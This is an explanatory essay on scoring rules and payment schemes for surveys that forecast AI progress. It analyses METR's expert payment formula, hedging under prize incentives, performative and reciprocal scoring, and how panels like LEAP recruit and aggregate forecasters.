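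An 80% range runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. Adding the pinball losses for the two ends and multiplying by ten gives the width of the range plus ten times how far the result falls outside it. Gneiting and Raftery call this the interval score. If a forecaster says 40% to 60% on a benchmark and the result is 65%, her loss is 20 + 10 × 5, or 70 points. A wider range of 35% to 65% would have reduced her loss to 30. Forecasters can follow this without calculus, which is an advantage in a survey.

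Organisers can score a full distribution with the continuous ranked probability score. A distribution implies a probability that the result will be at or below any given threshold. The score adds up the Brier scores of these probabilities across all possible thresholds, and is in the units of the result, such as percentage points. For a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error, so organisers can compare people who gave a distribution with people who gave only a best guess.

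Suppose one forecaster predicts a benchmark score with a bell-shaped distribution centred on 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and another predicts only the number 60%. If the result is exactly 60%, the first forecaster loses 2.3 points and the second loses nothing. If the result is 70%, the first loses 6.0 points and the second loses 10. Someone who believes the bell-shaped distribution expects to lose 5.6 points by reporting all of it and 8.0 by reporting only its centre. Forecasters who are uncertain therefore expect a smaller loss if they report their uncertainty.

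Few people can draw their beliefs as a probability curve, but organisers can ask for a few quantiles instead. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked language models for five quantiles (10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%), joined them with straight lines, and computed the continuous ranked probability score from the result. This leaves a tenth of the probability below the lowest quantile and a tenth above the highest for the organisers to place, so they should announce how they will place it.

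Their experiment shows how much the choice of rule can matter. The models forecast events in a simulated strategy game. At the longest horizon, the more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions under the Brier score (a rank correlation of 0.45 between capability and accuracy) but worse on quantities under the continuous ranked probability score (−0.42). Merrill and colleagues could also produce this reversal by turning the same quantile forecasts into yes-or-no ones, so the questions themselves do not explain it. More capable models had raised their 90% quantiles to follow rapid growth, and when the growth stopped abruptly, those quantiles were far too high. A Brier score at one threshold measures only which side of the threshold a forecast favoured, and how strongly.

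Merrill and colleagues found the effect when growth was accelerating and might suddenly stop, but not in influenza data or in a control with steady growth. It may not carry over to human forecasters. But METR's time horizons have also grown at an accelerating rate, so organisers who want to know what people expect at the extremes should pay for quantiles there.

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that every proper scoring rule favours a perfect forecaster in the long run, but that different rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. All real forecasters are imperfect, so organisers who choose the rule after seeing the answers partly determine who wins.

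### METR's payment formula

METR asked the 88 experts in its 2025 survey for one number each, and offered to pay

max(0, $50 × (1 − (true answer − guessed answer)²)).

This is squared error turned into a payment, with a floor at zero so that nobody could lose money.

The experts forecast a ratio, which the instructions in Becker and colleagues' appendix define as the mean time with no AI divided by the mean time with AI allowed. An answer of 2 meant that tasks took half as long with AI, and an answer of 0.5 meant that they took twice as long. The paper reports its results on a different scale, as the change in time when programmers could use AI.

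Suppose an expert expected tasks to take 38% less time with AI. METR's scale divides the time without AI by the time with it, so she would answer 1/0.62, or 1.61. Tasks actually took 19% more time, which is 1/1.19, or 0.84, on that scale. She missed by 0.77, so her payment is $50 × (1 − 0.77²), or about $20. If METR had instead asked for the time with AI divided by the time without it, she would have answered 0.62 against a result of 1.19. She would have missed by 0.57 and earned about $34, two-thirds more for the same belief and the same trial result.

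This happens because slowdowns can only give METR's ratio a value between 0 and 1, while speedups can give it any value above 1. If AI had made no difference, an expert who predicted that it would halve the time would have earned nothing, while one who predicted that it would double the time would have earned $37.50. Using the logarithm of the ratio would have fixed this, because halving and doubling are equally far from no change on a logarithmic scale. The expert in the example would then have earned about $29 whichever way METR put the question. METR's statistical analysis already used the logarithm of completion time.

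The direction of the ratio also affects how to read the published forecasts. Someone who thinks ratios of 1.0 and 3.0 are equally likely has a mean of 2.0, which METR would convert into 50% less time. Asked for the inverse ratio, she would report the average of 1 and ⅓, which is 0.67, or 33% less time. Becker and colleagues mention in a footnote that the two need not match. The conversion always exaggerates the expected saving for a forecaster who reports her mean, but probably not by much here. An expert with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3 would be recorded as predicting 37.5% less time after conversion and about 35% if asked directly, a small difference compared with the gap between the forecasts and the result.

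The payment also depends on whether the raw or adjusted result is used. METR's instructions described a ratio of mean times, and the raw times in the trial were 34% longer with AI. The published figure of 19% comes from a regression that adjusts for the fact that the tasks done with AI were slightly harder to begin with. Since the experts were predicting METR's own estimate, the adjusted figure presumably determined their payments. If the raw figure had been used, the expert who answered 1.61 would have received about $13 instead of $20.

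### The floor at zero

Without the floor, METR's formula would be proper for the mean. But an expert who guessed 1.0 when the answer was 3.0 would owe METR $150, because the formula would give $50 × (1 − 2²). Few people would take part in a survey on those terms, and the floor replaces the debt with a payment of zero.

But the floor also means that every miss of 1.0 or more earns nothing, which changes the best answer for anyone who is very uncertain. An expert might think that 1.0 and 3.0 are equally likely. If she reports her mean, 2.0, she will miss by exactly 1.0 either way and earn nothing. If she reports 1.0, she has an even chance of earning $50 and otherwise earns nothing, so she expects $25. Without the floor, she would expect $0 from reporting 2.0 and a loss of $50 from reporting 1.0, so the mean would be the better answer.

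An even split between two distant values is an extreme case. A more realistic expert might give an 80% chance to a ratio of 1.2 and a 20% chance to a ratio of 3.0. On average, she would earn about $35 by reporting her mean of 1.56 and $40 by reporting 1.2. She does best by leaving the unlikely large speedup out of her answer.

Becker and colleagues concede in another footnote that the floor makes the rule improper, but say they used it "for simplicity and clarity". The choice was defensible. The floor doesn't affect an expert who is sure that the ratio lies between, say, 0.8 and 1.7, because no answer in that range can miss by 1.0. It also seems unlikely to explain why the experts' forecasts were so inaccurate. A ratio of times cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so an uncertain expert's beliefs will usually have a long tail toward large speedups. An expert who ignored that tail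 because of the floor would give a lower answer, but METR's experts gave answers that were too high.

Organisers who want a proper scoring rule can limit both answers and results to a stated range, such as 0 to 4, and divide the error by the width of the range before squaring it. The payment then cannot fall below zero, so it needs no floor. Applying METR's formula to the logarithm of the ratio between answer and result also helps, because the floor then matters only when an answer is wrong by a factor of more than 2.7. The expert torn between 1.0 and 3.0 would then do best by reporting 1.73, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. She would earn about $35 on average, compared with $25 for reporting 1.0.

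### How much an honest answer is worth

A proper rule guarantees that the truth pays best, but it may pay only slightly better than something near the truth. Without the floor, an expert's expected payment under METR's formula is

$50 × (1 − variance − (report − mean)²),

where the variance and the mean describe her own beliefs about the ratio. If she shades her report by 0.1, for example by saying 1.5 when she believes 1.6, she loses $50 × 0.01, or 50 cents. Shading by 0.2 costs $2. An expert who would rather look cautious, or enthusiastic, can do so for less than the price of a coffee.

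The same is true of the Brier score. With $50 at stake, someone who believes 70% but says 80% also expects to lose 50 cents. Because the expected loss grows with the square of the gap between the stated and believed probabilities, the rule deters large exaggerations much more than small adjustments. That may be enough for a survey like METR's, in which the average forecast got the direction of the effect wrong.

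The formula also rewards effort very little. An expert whose beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.3 has a variance of 0.09, so her uncertainty costs her $4.50 on average. She could expect to gain at most that much from further reading, even if it told her the exact answer. About a third of the experts had a maximum of $100, and they could expect to gain at most $9, assuming METR simply doubled the formula for them. Most of the money therefore went to people for having a reasonable opinion, and hardly any for forming it carefully.

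Limiting answers to a range to avoid the floor weakens the incentive further. With a range of 0 to 4, the formula divides every squared error by 16, so shading a report by 0.1 costs the expert only about 3 cents. Raising the maximum payment works, but it is expensive. For the same shading to cost $10 under METR's formula, even without the range, the maximum would have to be $1,000 per expert, or up to $88,000 for the whole survey.

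## Why payment can fail to produce honest forecasts

Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasting is the best strategy only for a forecaster who cares solely about her average payment and whose forecast does not affect the result. Real forecasters may dislike risk, want to beat each other, own shares in AI companies, or know that someone will act on their forecasts. Organisers also cannot apply the rule if they never get a result.

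### Caution, and payment in chances of a prize

A forecaster who dislikes risk may report a probability closer to 50% than the one she believes, because doing so makes her payment less variable. Suppose organisers pay $50 × (1 − Brier loss), and she believes an event is 80% likely. If she says 80%, she receives $48 if it happens and $18 if it doesn't. If she says 70%, she receives $45.50 or $25.50, which is 50 cents less on average but narrows the gap between the two payments from $30 to $20. Saying 50% guarantees her $37.50. If her satisfaction grew with the square root of the payment, a common textbook model of risk aversion, her best answer would be about 74%.

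*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) proposes paying in chances of a fixed prize instead. The organisers calculate the forecaster's loss, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and award the prize if the number is larger than the loss. Her chance of winning is therefore 1 − loss. She either gets the prize or doesn't, so no forecast can guarantee her a middling payment. However much she dislikes risk, she should want the highest chance of winning, which she gets by reporting what she believes. If she believes 80%, her overall chance of winning is 84% when she says 80%, 83% when she says 70%, and 80% when she says 60%.

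It is hard to test whether people respond to this rule honestly, because researchers can't see what people believe. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) got around this by telling undergraduates in Pittsburgh the probability they would have to report. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the students learned the probability that it was red, such as two in ten. They were first asked to state that probability, with a chance of winning $8 under the binarised rule. The researchers told everyone that the most accurate answer gave the best chance of winning. One group of about 60 students also saw, for each answer they considered, their exact chance of winning if the urn was red and if it was blue. A second group of about the same size did not see these figures.

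The students who saw the figures gave a false probability 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who didn't. When the true probability was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. The average false answer was 17 points off. When the true probability was not 50%, more than half of the false answers from students who saw the figures lay between the true probability and 50%.

Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the false reports. Danz and colleagues measured the students' attitudes to risk and found that these did not predict who would misreport. The figures make hedging look attractive. If a student reports 70% instead of the correct 80%, her chance of winning rises from 36% to 51% with the less likely urn and falls only from 96% to 91% with the more likely one. But the second urn is four times as likely, so hedging lowers her overall chance of winning. When the researchers gave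 another group a calculator that combined the two chances, false answers fell to 32.5% and no longer leaned toward 50%. They also asked 162 people to choose between the pairs of chances without a forecasting question, and most didn't pick the best pair.

Hedging of this kind can hide real differences between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of confidence and competition, in which people estimate their chance of having won an arithmetic contest. Without the payment figures, men put their chances 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. With the figures, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. A survey comparing domain experts with superforecasters could lose a real disagreement in the same way. (The *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull toward the centre, but it uses the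 original laboratory data, so it checks the analysis and not whether other people behave like these students.)

The problem also appeared under the ordinary quadratic rule, where detailed figures raised the rate of false answers from about 26% to 39%, though risk aversion may have contributed. The best remedy in these experiments was a brief verbal account of how the prize was decided, with no table of chances. It produced false answers 24.5% of the time, close to the rate with no account at all. Organisers could name the quantity they want, say truthfully that an honest answer pays best, and offer the formula to anyone who asks. In the group without figures, one student in 60 asked for it.

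This counts against Gneiting's suggestion that organisers announce the formula, since they can tell forecasters what to report by naming the quantity, which doesn't invite hedging. Economists and machine learning researchers are probably less easily misled than undergraduates. The calculator, at least, was most helpful to students who did well on a test of reflective thinking. But METR gave its experts the formula in their instructions and had no comparison group, so it is unknown whether the formula affected their answers.

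### Prizes for the best forecaster

Many organisers give a prize to whoever scores best. One large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is easier to administer. But it makes forecasters want to outscore everyone else rather than just score well.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* of two forecasters competing for a prize. One believes an event is 80% likely, and the other believes it is 90% likely. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen. If she says 95% instead, she wins whenever it does happen, which raises her chance of winning, by her own estimate, from 20% to 80%.

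Even a forecaster who knows an event's true probability may never win. Suppose the event has a 50% chance, and three people forecast 40%, 50% and 60%. The person who said 60% wins if it happens and the person who said 40% wins if it doesn't, so the person who said 50% never wins. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018) noted this possibility in an earlier version of the paper.

When forecasters predict a number and the closest one wins, they may gain by moving slightly away from each other's forecasts instead of exaggerating. If three people all think a benchmark score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, and all say 50%, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If one of them says 49% instead, she wins nearly half the time.

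Contestants do sometimes choose their forecasts to win a prize rather than to be accurate. Kaggle, a website for data science contests, runs one each year on a US college basketball tournament. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, explained that he had modelled both the matches and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. That entry wasn't designed to give the organiser his best forecast of the matches, and he spent effort on modelling his rivals that he could have spent on basketball.

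Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best for every forecaster unless it picks the winner partly by chance. Without chance, a contest has only as many possible results as it has entrants, while each entrant can choose from infinitely many forecasts. Some dishonest forecasts must then do just as well as the honest one. Their solution is a lottery in which accuracy buys a better chance. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

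1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier loss. She can't affect the others' scores, so she maximises her chance by maximising her own expected score, which means being honest. In the example of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she says 80% and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%.

The lottery's design keeps forecasters honest, but it also means the prize often goes to someone other than the best forecaster. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so in a survey of 88 people even a perfect forecaster competing with hopeless ones would win less than 3% of the time. *WOMAC* (2025), which proposes another kind of contest, argues that such lotteries add noise to results that were already noisy. Witkowski and colleagues reduce the noise by running a separate lottery for each question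 and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the best forecaster almost always wins. But honesty is then guaranteed only if learning about one question would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. AI benchmarks are far from meeting this condition, because one strong new model can break the record on several of them at once.

Organisers who don't need a winner can avoid the problem by paying each person for her own score, as METR did. Leaderboards and titles recreate it even without money. The tournament that produced the first superforecasters gave the top 2% that title and a trip to a conference, which gave ambitious forecasters a reason to exaggerate. The title still has some value, because ranking people over many questions tends to find those who are close to the best.

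### What $50 can compete with

A forecaster may also want to look bold, protect a theory she has published, support the price of her shares, or persuade a government to act. Even a weak motive of this kind can affect her answer, because a small lie barely reduces her expected payment.

Suppose that each 0.1 an expert adds to her honest answer in METR's survey brings her an outside benefit worth $2. Ignoring the floor on payments, she does best by adding 0.2, which brings her $4 of outside benefit and costs her $2. Raising the maximum payment to $500 would reduce the exaggeration to 0.02 but not eliminate it. Any outside benefit that grows steadily with the size of the exaggeration will cause some exaggeration.

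Organisers can weaken some motives for dishonest forecasts by keeping individual answers secret, which costs less than raising payments. If they publish only the average, nobody can admire or punish a forecaster for her answer, and one person has little influence on policy. For example, one of METR's 54 machine learning experts would have had to raise her answer by 0.54 to move her group's average by 0.01. Organisers can also ask forecasters to disclose their shareholdings and check whether shareholders gave different answers from the rest. Neither measure helps against a motive that the whole group shares. Employees of AI companies have a particular conflict of interest when the forecast concerns their own employer's tests.

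The experimental evidence on whether payment improves forecasts is mixed. Danz and colleagues cite three earlier studies, by Gächter and Renner, by Wang, and by Trautmann and van de Kuilen, as evidence that paying for accuracy works better than not paying. More recently, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarised rule and another complex payment method with asking people online what they thought, without paying for accuracy. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their study, concludes that the theoretical advantages of the paid methods don't always lead to better data.

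These findings are compatible. Payment may help mainly by getting people to take the question seriously, in which case the exact formula matters little. The Pittsburgh results fit this explanation, since the most truthful students were those who knew there was a prize but not how their chances of winning it were determined. However, people in such experiments have no reason to lie about an urn, so the results are weak evidence of how a researcher would answer when their reputation depends on it.

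Payment might also weaken people's own interest in a task. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, review the debate over this effect and side with psychologists who think rewards strengthen interest when people see them as recognition of achievement. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggest that both money and interest matter. The post reports on the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risks of global catastrophe. One participant kept going because of a promise to take part, a belief in the value of forecasting, and the money. Another spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics and gradually lost interest.

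This suggests that the $50 in METR's survey was enough to show experts that accuracy mattered, but not enough to outweigh a serious stake in the answer. An expert who privately expected AI to make no difference, but answered 1.61 to look optimistic, would have given up about $19. Some experts may therefore have exaggerated despite the payment formula. It seems unlikely that most did, because they had little to gain from an answer about one trial of 16 programmers, so their forecasts were probably honest but wrong.

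### Forecasts that change the result

The proof that the Brier score is proper assumes that no report can change the part of the expected loss that comes from uncertainty about the event. If the forecast influences the event, the report can change that part too, and a forecaster can reduce her expected loss by making the event easier to predict.

When a forecast affects the result it predicts, an inaccurate forecast can pay better than an accurate one. Suppose a widely read forecast that some model will solve a benchmark encourages companies to try, so that the chance of success is 10% plus 0.8 times the forecast. A forecast of 50% is accurate, because it produces a 50% chance, and its expected loss is 0.25. A forecast of 100% produces a 90% chance, so it is wrong by ten points, but its expected loss is only 0.10. A forecast of zero does equally well. Few forecasts have so much influence,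 but a weaker effect can still reward inaccuracy. If the chance is 72% plus a tenth of the forecast, the accurate forecast is 80%, and the one that pays best is about 84%.

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. In a simplified version of the Covid-19 example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, the government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. There are then few cases if the forecast is above 50% and many otherwise, so every forecast is inaccurate. The paper proposes asking for two forecasts, one assuming distancing and one assuming no distancing. Both can be accurate because the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision.

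But asking for forecasts of each option gives the forecaster a new reason to lie if someone will use them to choose between the options. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains this with an example from Othman and Sandholm, adapted here to an AI company. Suppose the company can train a model in two ways and wants it to pass a safety test. The forecaster believes the first way has a 50% chance of success and the second 25%, and the company will choose whichever she rates higher. If she is honest, it chooses the first, and her expected logarithmic loss is 0.69. If she says the first way has only a 20% chance, the company chooses the second, and her honest forecast of 25% for that one has an expected loss of 0.56. Her false forecast is never scored, because nobody trains the model the first way. She therefore expects to earn more by lying, even though by her own estimate this halves the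 company's chance of success.

One way to prevent this is for the company to choose at random some of the time, so that any forecast might be scored, but few companies would agree to pick a bad option on purpose. Hudson suggests using several forecasters and paying each one her own score minus the average of the others', the same subtraction Witkowski and colleagues use in their lottery. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the company toward a predictable option, because that option is easier for everyone to predict. Hudson's main proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, and the only experiments used AI models in a toy environment, so it is unclear how well the method would work with people who disagree.

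*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* also proposes basing the payment on an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the true probability, which leaves out the unavoidable uncertainty. Estimating the squared gap without bias takes more than one yes-or-no result. Two independent results under the same forecast are enough, because multiplying the two errors gives the squared gap on average. Organisers of an AI survey will rarely have two such results, so keeping the forecasts secret is usually more practical, provided nobody needs them early.

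### Paying for predictions of other forecasters

Some of the most important questions won't be answered in time to pay forecasters. Suppose someone forecasts the chance of human extinction by 2100. If humans go extinct, no forecaster will be alive to be paid, and if they survive, the organisers can't settle the question until 2100.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters to predict each other's forecasts instead. The organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. They can score the predictions as soon as both teams have answered. They hope each team will reason that the other is looking for the truth, and that the best way to predict its answer is to do the same. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the accurate answer as a Schelling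 point, an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

Forecasters who are scored on how well they predict each other's answers could settle on an inaccurate one. If they all expected the others to say 50%, they would all earn full marks by saying 50%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that collusion and low-effort guessing can also be stable strategies, and that organisers need ground rules to make them impractical. Keeping the teams apart and choosing people with a record of careful forecasting both help.

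Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to an ordinary proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can work when forecasters have useful information and know that others have it too, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, since nobody has a record of accuracy on that question.

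In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. Few people changed their minds, so the bonuses for persuasion achieved little. Participants who predicted others' forecasts better gave lower estimates of every kind of risk.

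That last result can be explained without assuming that the lower estimates are right. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so a person with typical opinions will predict the group well even if the group is wrong. This problem affects reciprocal scoring in general. If a forecaster alone has good evidence that a risk is 20% but expects the other team's median to be 1%, she earns the most by answering 1%, and the organisers lose her information.

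In METR's survey, the two groups' average forecasts were one percentage point apart, and both were far from the result. If METR had paid each group to predict the other's average, using the same formula, an expert who gave her own group's average would have earned almost the full $50 instead of about $20.

The format of a question can also lead a whole group to make the same error. According to the discussion below the institute's post, a survey of the public produced estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when it asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, which is plausible, but a commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could matter a lot. Reciprocal scoring would reward forecasters for predicting the format's effect on other forecasters' answers.

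Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that predicting opinions is less solid than predicting events. They would give the method weight only where it makes forecasts less noisy, less biased or better at predicting measurable outcomes. They also suggest asking both questions when an event will take years to resolve. Each forecaster states her own probability and separately predicts the other team's median. The organisers pay for the second answer now and can score the first when the event resolves. Asking both questions at least lets the forecaster with unusual evidence record her 20%.

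## Choosing, briefing and combining the forecasters

A payment rule can only get people to report what they think, so organisers also have to choose whom to ask, based on what the survey is for. To show that a result surprised specialists, they need to survey specialists whom readers would have trusted. If they only want the most accurate prediction, they may do better with people who know less about AI, or with an AI system.

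### What each kind of forecaster knows

Domain experts know things that the question leaves out, such as which benchmarks the laboratories care about. Governments also act on experts' opinions, so experts' mistakes matter more than other people's. Murphy and colleagues therefore chose LEAP's experts from the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. Expertise can also be a problem when it includes inside information, and several LEAP members skip questions on which they have it.

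Superforecasters have a record of accuracy and, judging by LEAP, put in more effort. In LEAP's first three surveys, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey and the median expert spent 44. The two groups mostly agreed, though experts expected slightly more progress. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers also differed little, so adding another profession to such a panel would probably not change its average much.

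A study's participants know their work better than any outsider, and METR asked both its programmers and outside experts for forecasts. But participants can influence the result. Paying a programmer for correctly predicting that AI will slow her down gives her a reason to work slowly. It is safer to ask participants for forecasts without paying them for accuracy, and to report their answers separately from the outside experts' forecasts.

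Surveying the public alongside experts shows whether expertise makes a difference to the forecast. The median member of LEAP's public sample expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 50% by the end of 2030, while the median expert expected 75%. Careless answers could cause such a gap, so Murphy and colleagues checked whether people who had forecast well in earlier studies answered differently. The correlations between past accuracy and these forecasts were weak, from −0.2 to 0.27, and varied in direction. Less accurate people expected faster progress in drug discovery and driverless taxis, but less investment in AI.

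### Who is invited and who answers

LEAP's organisers drew up lists of experts to invite instead of asking for volunteers. For computer science, they listed the most cited authors in AI, some younger authors, and the lead author of each of the best-reviewed papers at two major conferences. The economists were highly cited authors on technology and growth, and members of a standing panel of prominent US economists. From industry, they chose contributors to leading AI models and technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. For policy, they picked research staff at random from 62 think tanks, or AI groups within them. They lengthened the lists when too few people accepted.

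| Experts | On the full list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| All four | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The panel had 339 experts in all. Most of the other 59 probably came through recommendations, which produced 172 further invitations. People tend to recommend those who think as they do, so LEAP's organisers asked each person to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This precaution is easy to copy. Superforecasters were much easier to recruit, and 60 of the 67 invited took part, as did about 1,400 members of the public.

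When only 7% of the people invited respond, they may differ from those who don't. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, compared with 14% of the people invited. The definition of ties was broad and included anyone working on AI safety. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of respondents.

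Suppose people with ties to Effective Altruism put the chance of some event at 60% and everyone else puts it at 40%. The average forecast would be 42.8% among everyone invited but 45.6% among those who responded. This 2.8-point shift equals the difference in the group's share between invitees and respondents (14 percentage points) multiplied by the difference in opinion (20 points).

Organisers can correct for this by giving more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups. LEAP uses raking, a method from opinion polling that adjusts the weights repeatedly until the sample matches the invited population on each characteristic, such as age, continent and employer. Raking barely changed its main results. However, weighting works only if the laboratory staff who answered think like those who didn't. If the people who ignored the invitation were the busiest and most optimistic, doubling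 their colleagues' weight will not recover their views.

A longer survey may get an even smaller response. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were less eminent than those on the invitation list, and a larger share were European. Of those who took part, 10% had more than 10,000 citations, compared with 26% of the list. Nobel laureates and other well-known economists made up 11% of the list but two of the 69 economists in the final sample. Weighting by experience and continent made little difference to most results, but it made a moderate to large difference to the long-range forecasts of how many people will be in the labour force. Even those changes were small compared with the economists' own uncertainty.

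Dropout can change a panel's average even when nobody has changed their mind. The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second months, and by 4% between the second and third. If the 23% who left had an average forecast of 30 and those who stayed had an average of 50, the panel's average would rise from 45.4 to 50. Comparisons between two waves should therefore include only the people who answered both.

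### Monthly surveys and what members earn

LEAP's members receive five or six questions a month and explain each forecast in writing. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, they usually give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for each of several dates, by dragging points on a chart of past data or typing numbers. A member should think the result has a 50% chance of falling between her 25% and 75% quantiles. Three quantiles are quick to give, but they show little about how likely she thinks extreme results are. Karger and colleagues asked for 10% and 90% quantiles on their main questions.

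LEAP's organisers reject answers whose quantiles are in the wrong order. They also removed two experts and 35 members of the public who averaged under 15 minutes per survey and under ten words per explanation.

Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters earn half as much, and members of the public earn $8 per survey. At the median completion times, experts earn roughly $227 an hour and superforecasters $56. These payments depend only on finishing the survey, and the organisers add prizes for accuracy. They score probabilities with the Brier score, quantiles with pinball loss and single numbers with squared error, and rescale the scores so that hard questions, or questions with large units, don't dominate. Murphy and colleagues left the full prize formula for a later publication.

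They also give prizes for the best explanations, which human and AI judges choose using secret criteria. Karger and colleagues paid their experts $100 an hour for five to ten hours, and ten of them could win another $500 for their explanations, but nobody was paid for accuracy. That was reasonable for a survey with questions about 2050, but it means the experts had no more financial reason to be accurate than people answering an ordinary opinion survey.

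### What to tell forecasters

LEAP's question about FrontierMath is a good example of a full briefing. Members learned what the problems were like, how many fell into each tier of difficulty, how an earlier model had done on each tier, and that the best score so far was 19%. The organisers said who would settle the question and what would happen if the data were missing. If Epoch AI changed the problems, the organisers would pay for a test on the original ones. That rule covers the correction Epoch AI made in June 2026.

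A trial needs a different briefing, which should tell forecasters who takes part, what the treatment group receives, what the comparison group does instead, and which estimate the researchers will publish. Otherwise, their answers will partly reflect guesses about the study's design. METR reduced this problem by describing the study and its programmers to the experts.

Some evidence suggests that more detailed briefings make forecasts more accurate. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the public plans of economics studies and asked them to predict the results. Their forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer, although this varied between models. The pattern could also arise because researchers who write longer plans run studies that are easier to predict.

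But a plan can reveal the answer. Some plans contain results from a small pilot of the same study, which a forecaster can repeat. (Vivalt's results were similar without the papers that reported pilots.) The sample size can also be a clue, because researchers often calculate how many participants they need to detect the effect they expect. A forecaster who sees that calculation can copy their expectation. Organisers can leave out the calculation but state the sample size, which forecasters need to judge how far the published figure may differ from the true value.

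If the organisers have to reveal a pilot result, they should show it to every forecaster and use it as the baseline forecast. The useful measure is then how much closer the forecasts came to the final measured result than the pilot result did.

### Median, mean and pooled distribution

Suppose five people forecast the longest time horizon that METR will report for any model next year, and answer 10, 12, 15, 20 and 100 hours. The median is 15 hours, and the mean is 31.4 hours, which is higher than four of the five forecasts. If the result is 18 hours, the median is off by 3 hours and the mean by 13.4. If the result is 80 hours, the median is off by 65 hours and the mean by 48.6.

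The median would still be 15 if the fifth person had said 1,000 hours, whereas the mean would jump to 211. The median therefore protects well against typing errors and wild guesses, but it is a poor choice if the fifth person works at a laboratory and knows something the others don't. Murphy and colleagues cite research in which the simple median does well in many settings, so it is a sensible default. For a quantity that may double several times, averaging the logarithms is a useful compromise, which gives 20.5 hours in this example.

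When forecasters divide 100% between several outcomes, the medians for those outcomes may not add up to 100%. LEAP uses means for such questions.

A pooled distribution averages the forecasters' probabilities instead of their best guesses. Suppose four of five forecasters give a 2% chance to a result above 50 hours and the fifth gives 90%. The pooled chance is (4 × 2% + 90%)/5, or 19.6%, while the median is 2%. Pooling keeps the dissenter's view as a serious possibility, which matters to anyone preparing for a bad outcome. However, a pool of well-calibrated forecasts is generally not well calibrated and is usually too wide.

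Pooling also shows how much of the spread comes from disagreement. The variance of the pool is

average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

If the five answers above are means and each person's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 10 hours, the first term is 100 and the second is about 1,188. Disagreement then accounts for 92% of the total. Across LEAP's questions, disagreement accounted for 51% and individual uncertainty for 49%.

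Readers need to know which method produced a published range. The LEAP experts' median forecast was that generative AI would assist 18% of US working hours in 2030. The median of their 25% quantiles was 9%, and the median of their 75% quantiles was 28%. The middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. The first range shows how unsure a typical expert was. The pooled range is wider because it also includes disagreement between experts. LEAP builds the pooled distribution by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three quantiles, so the distribution's extremes depend heavily on the shape of the curve.

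### AI systems as forecasters

Vivalt's test is close to what organisers of trial surveys need. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first became public in 2026, after the models' stated training cutoffs. The models could not search the web. Vivalt expressed every effect in standard deviations of the outcome, so an effect on exam scores could be compared with one on earnings.

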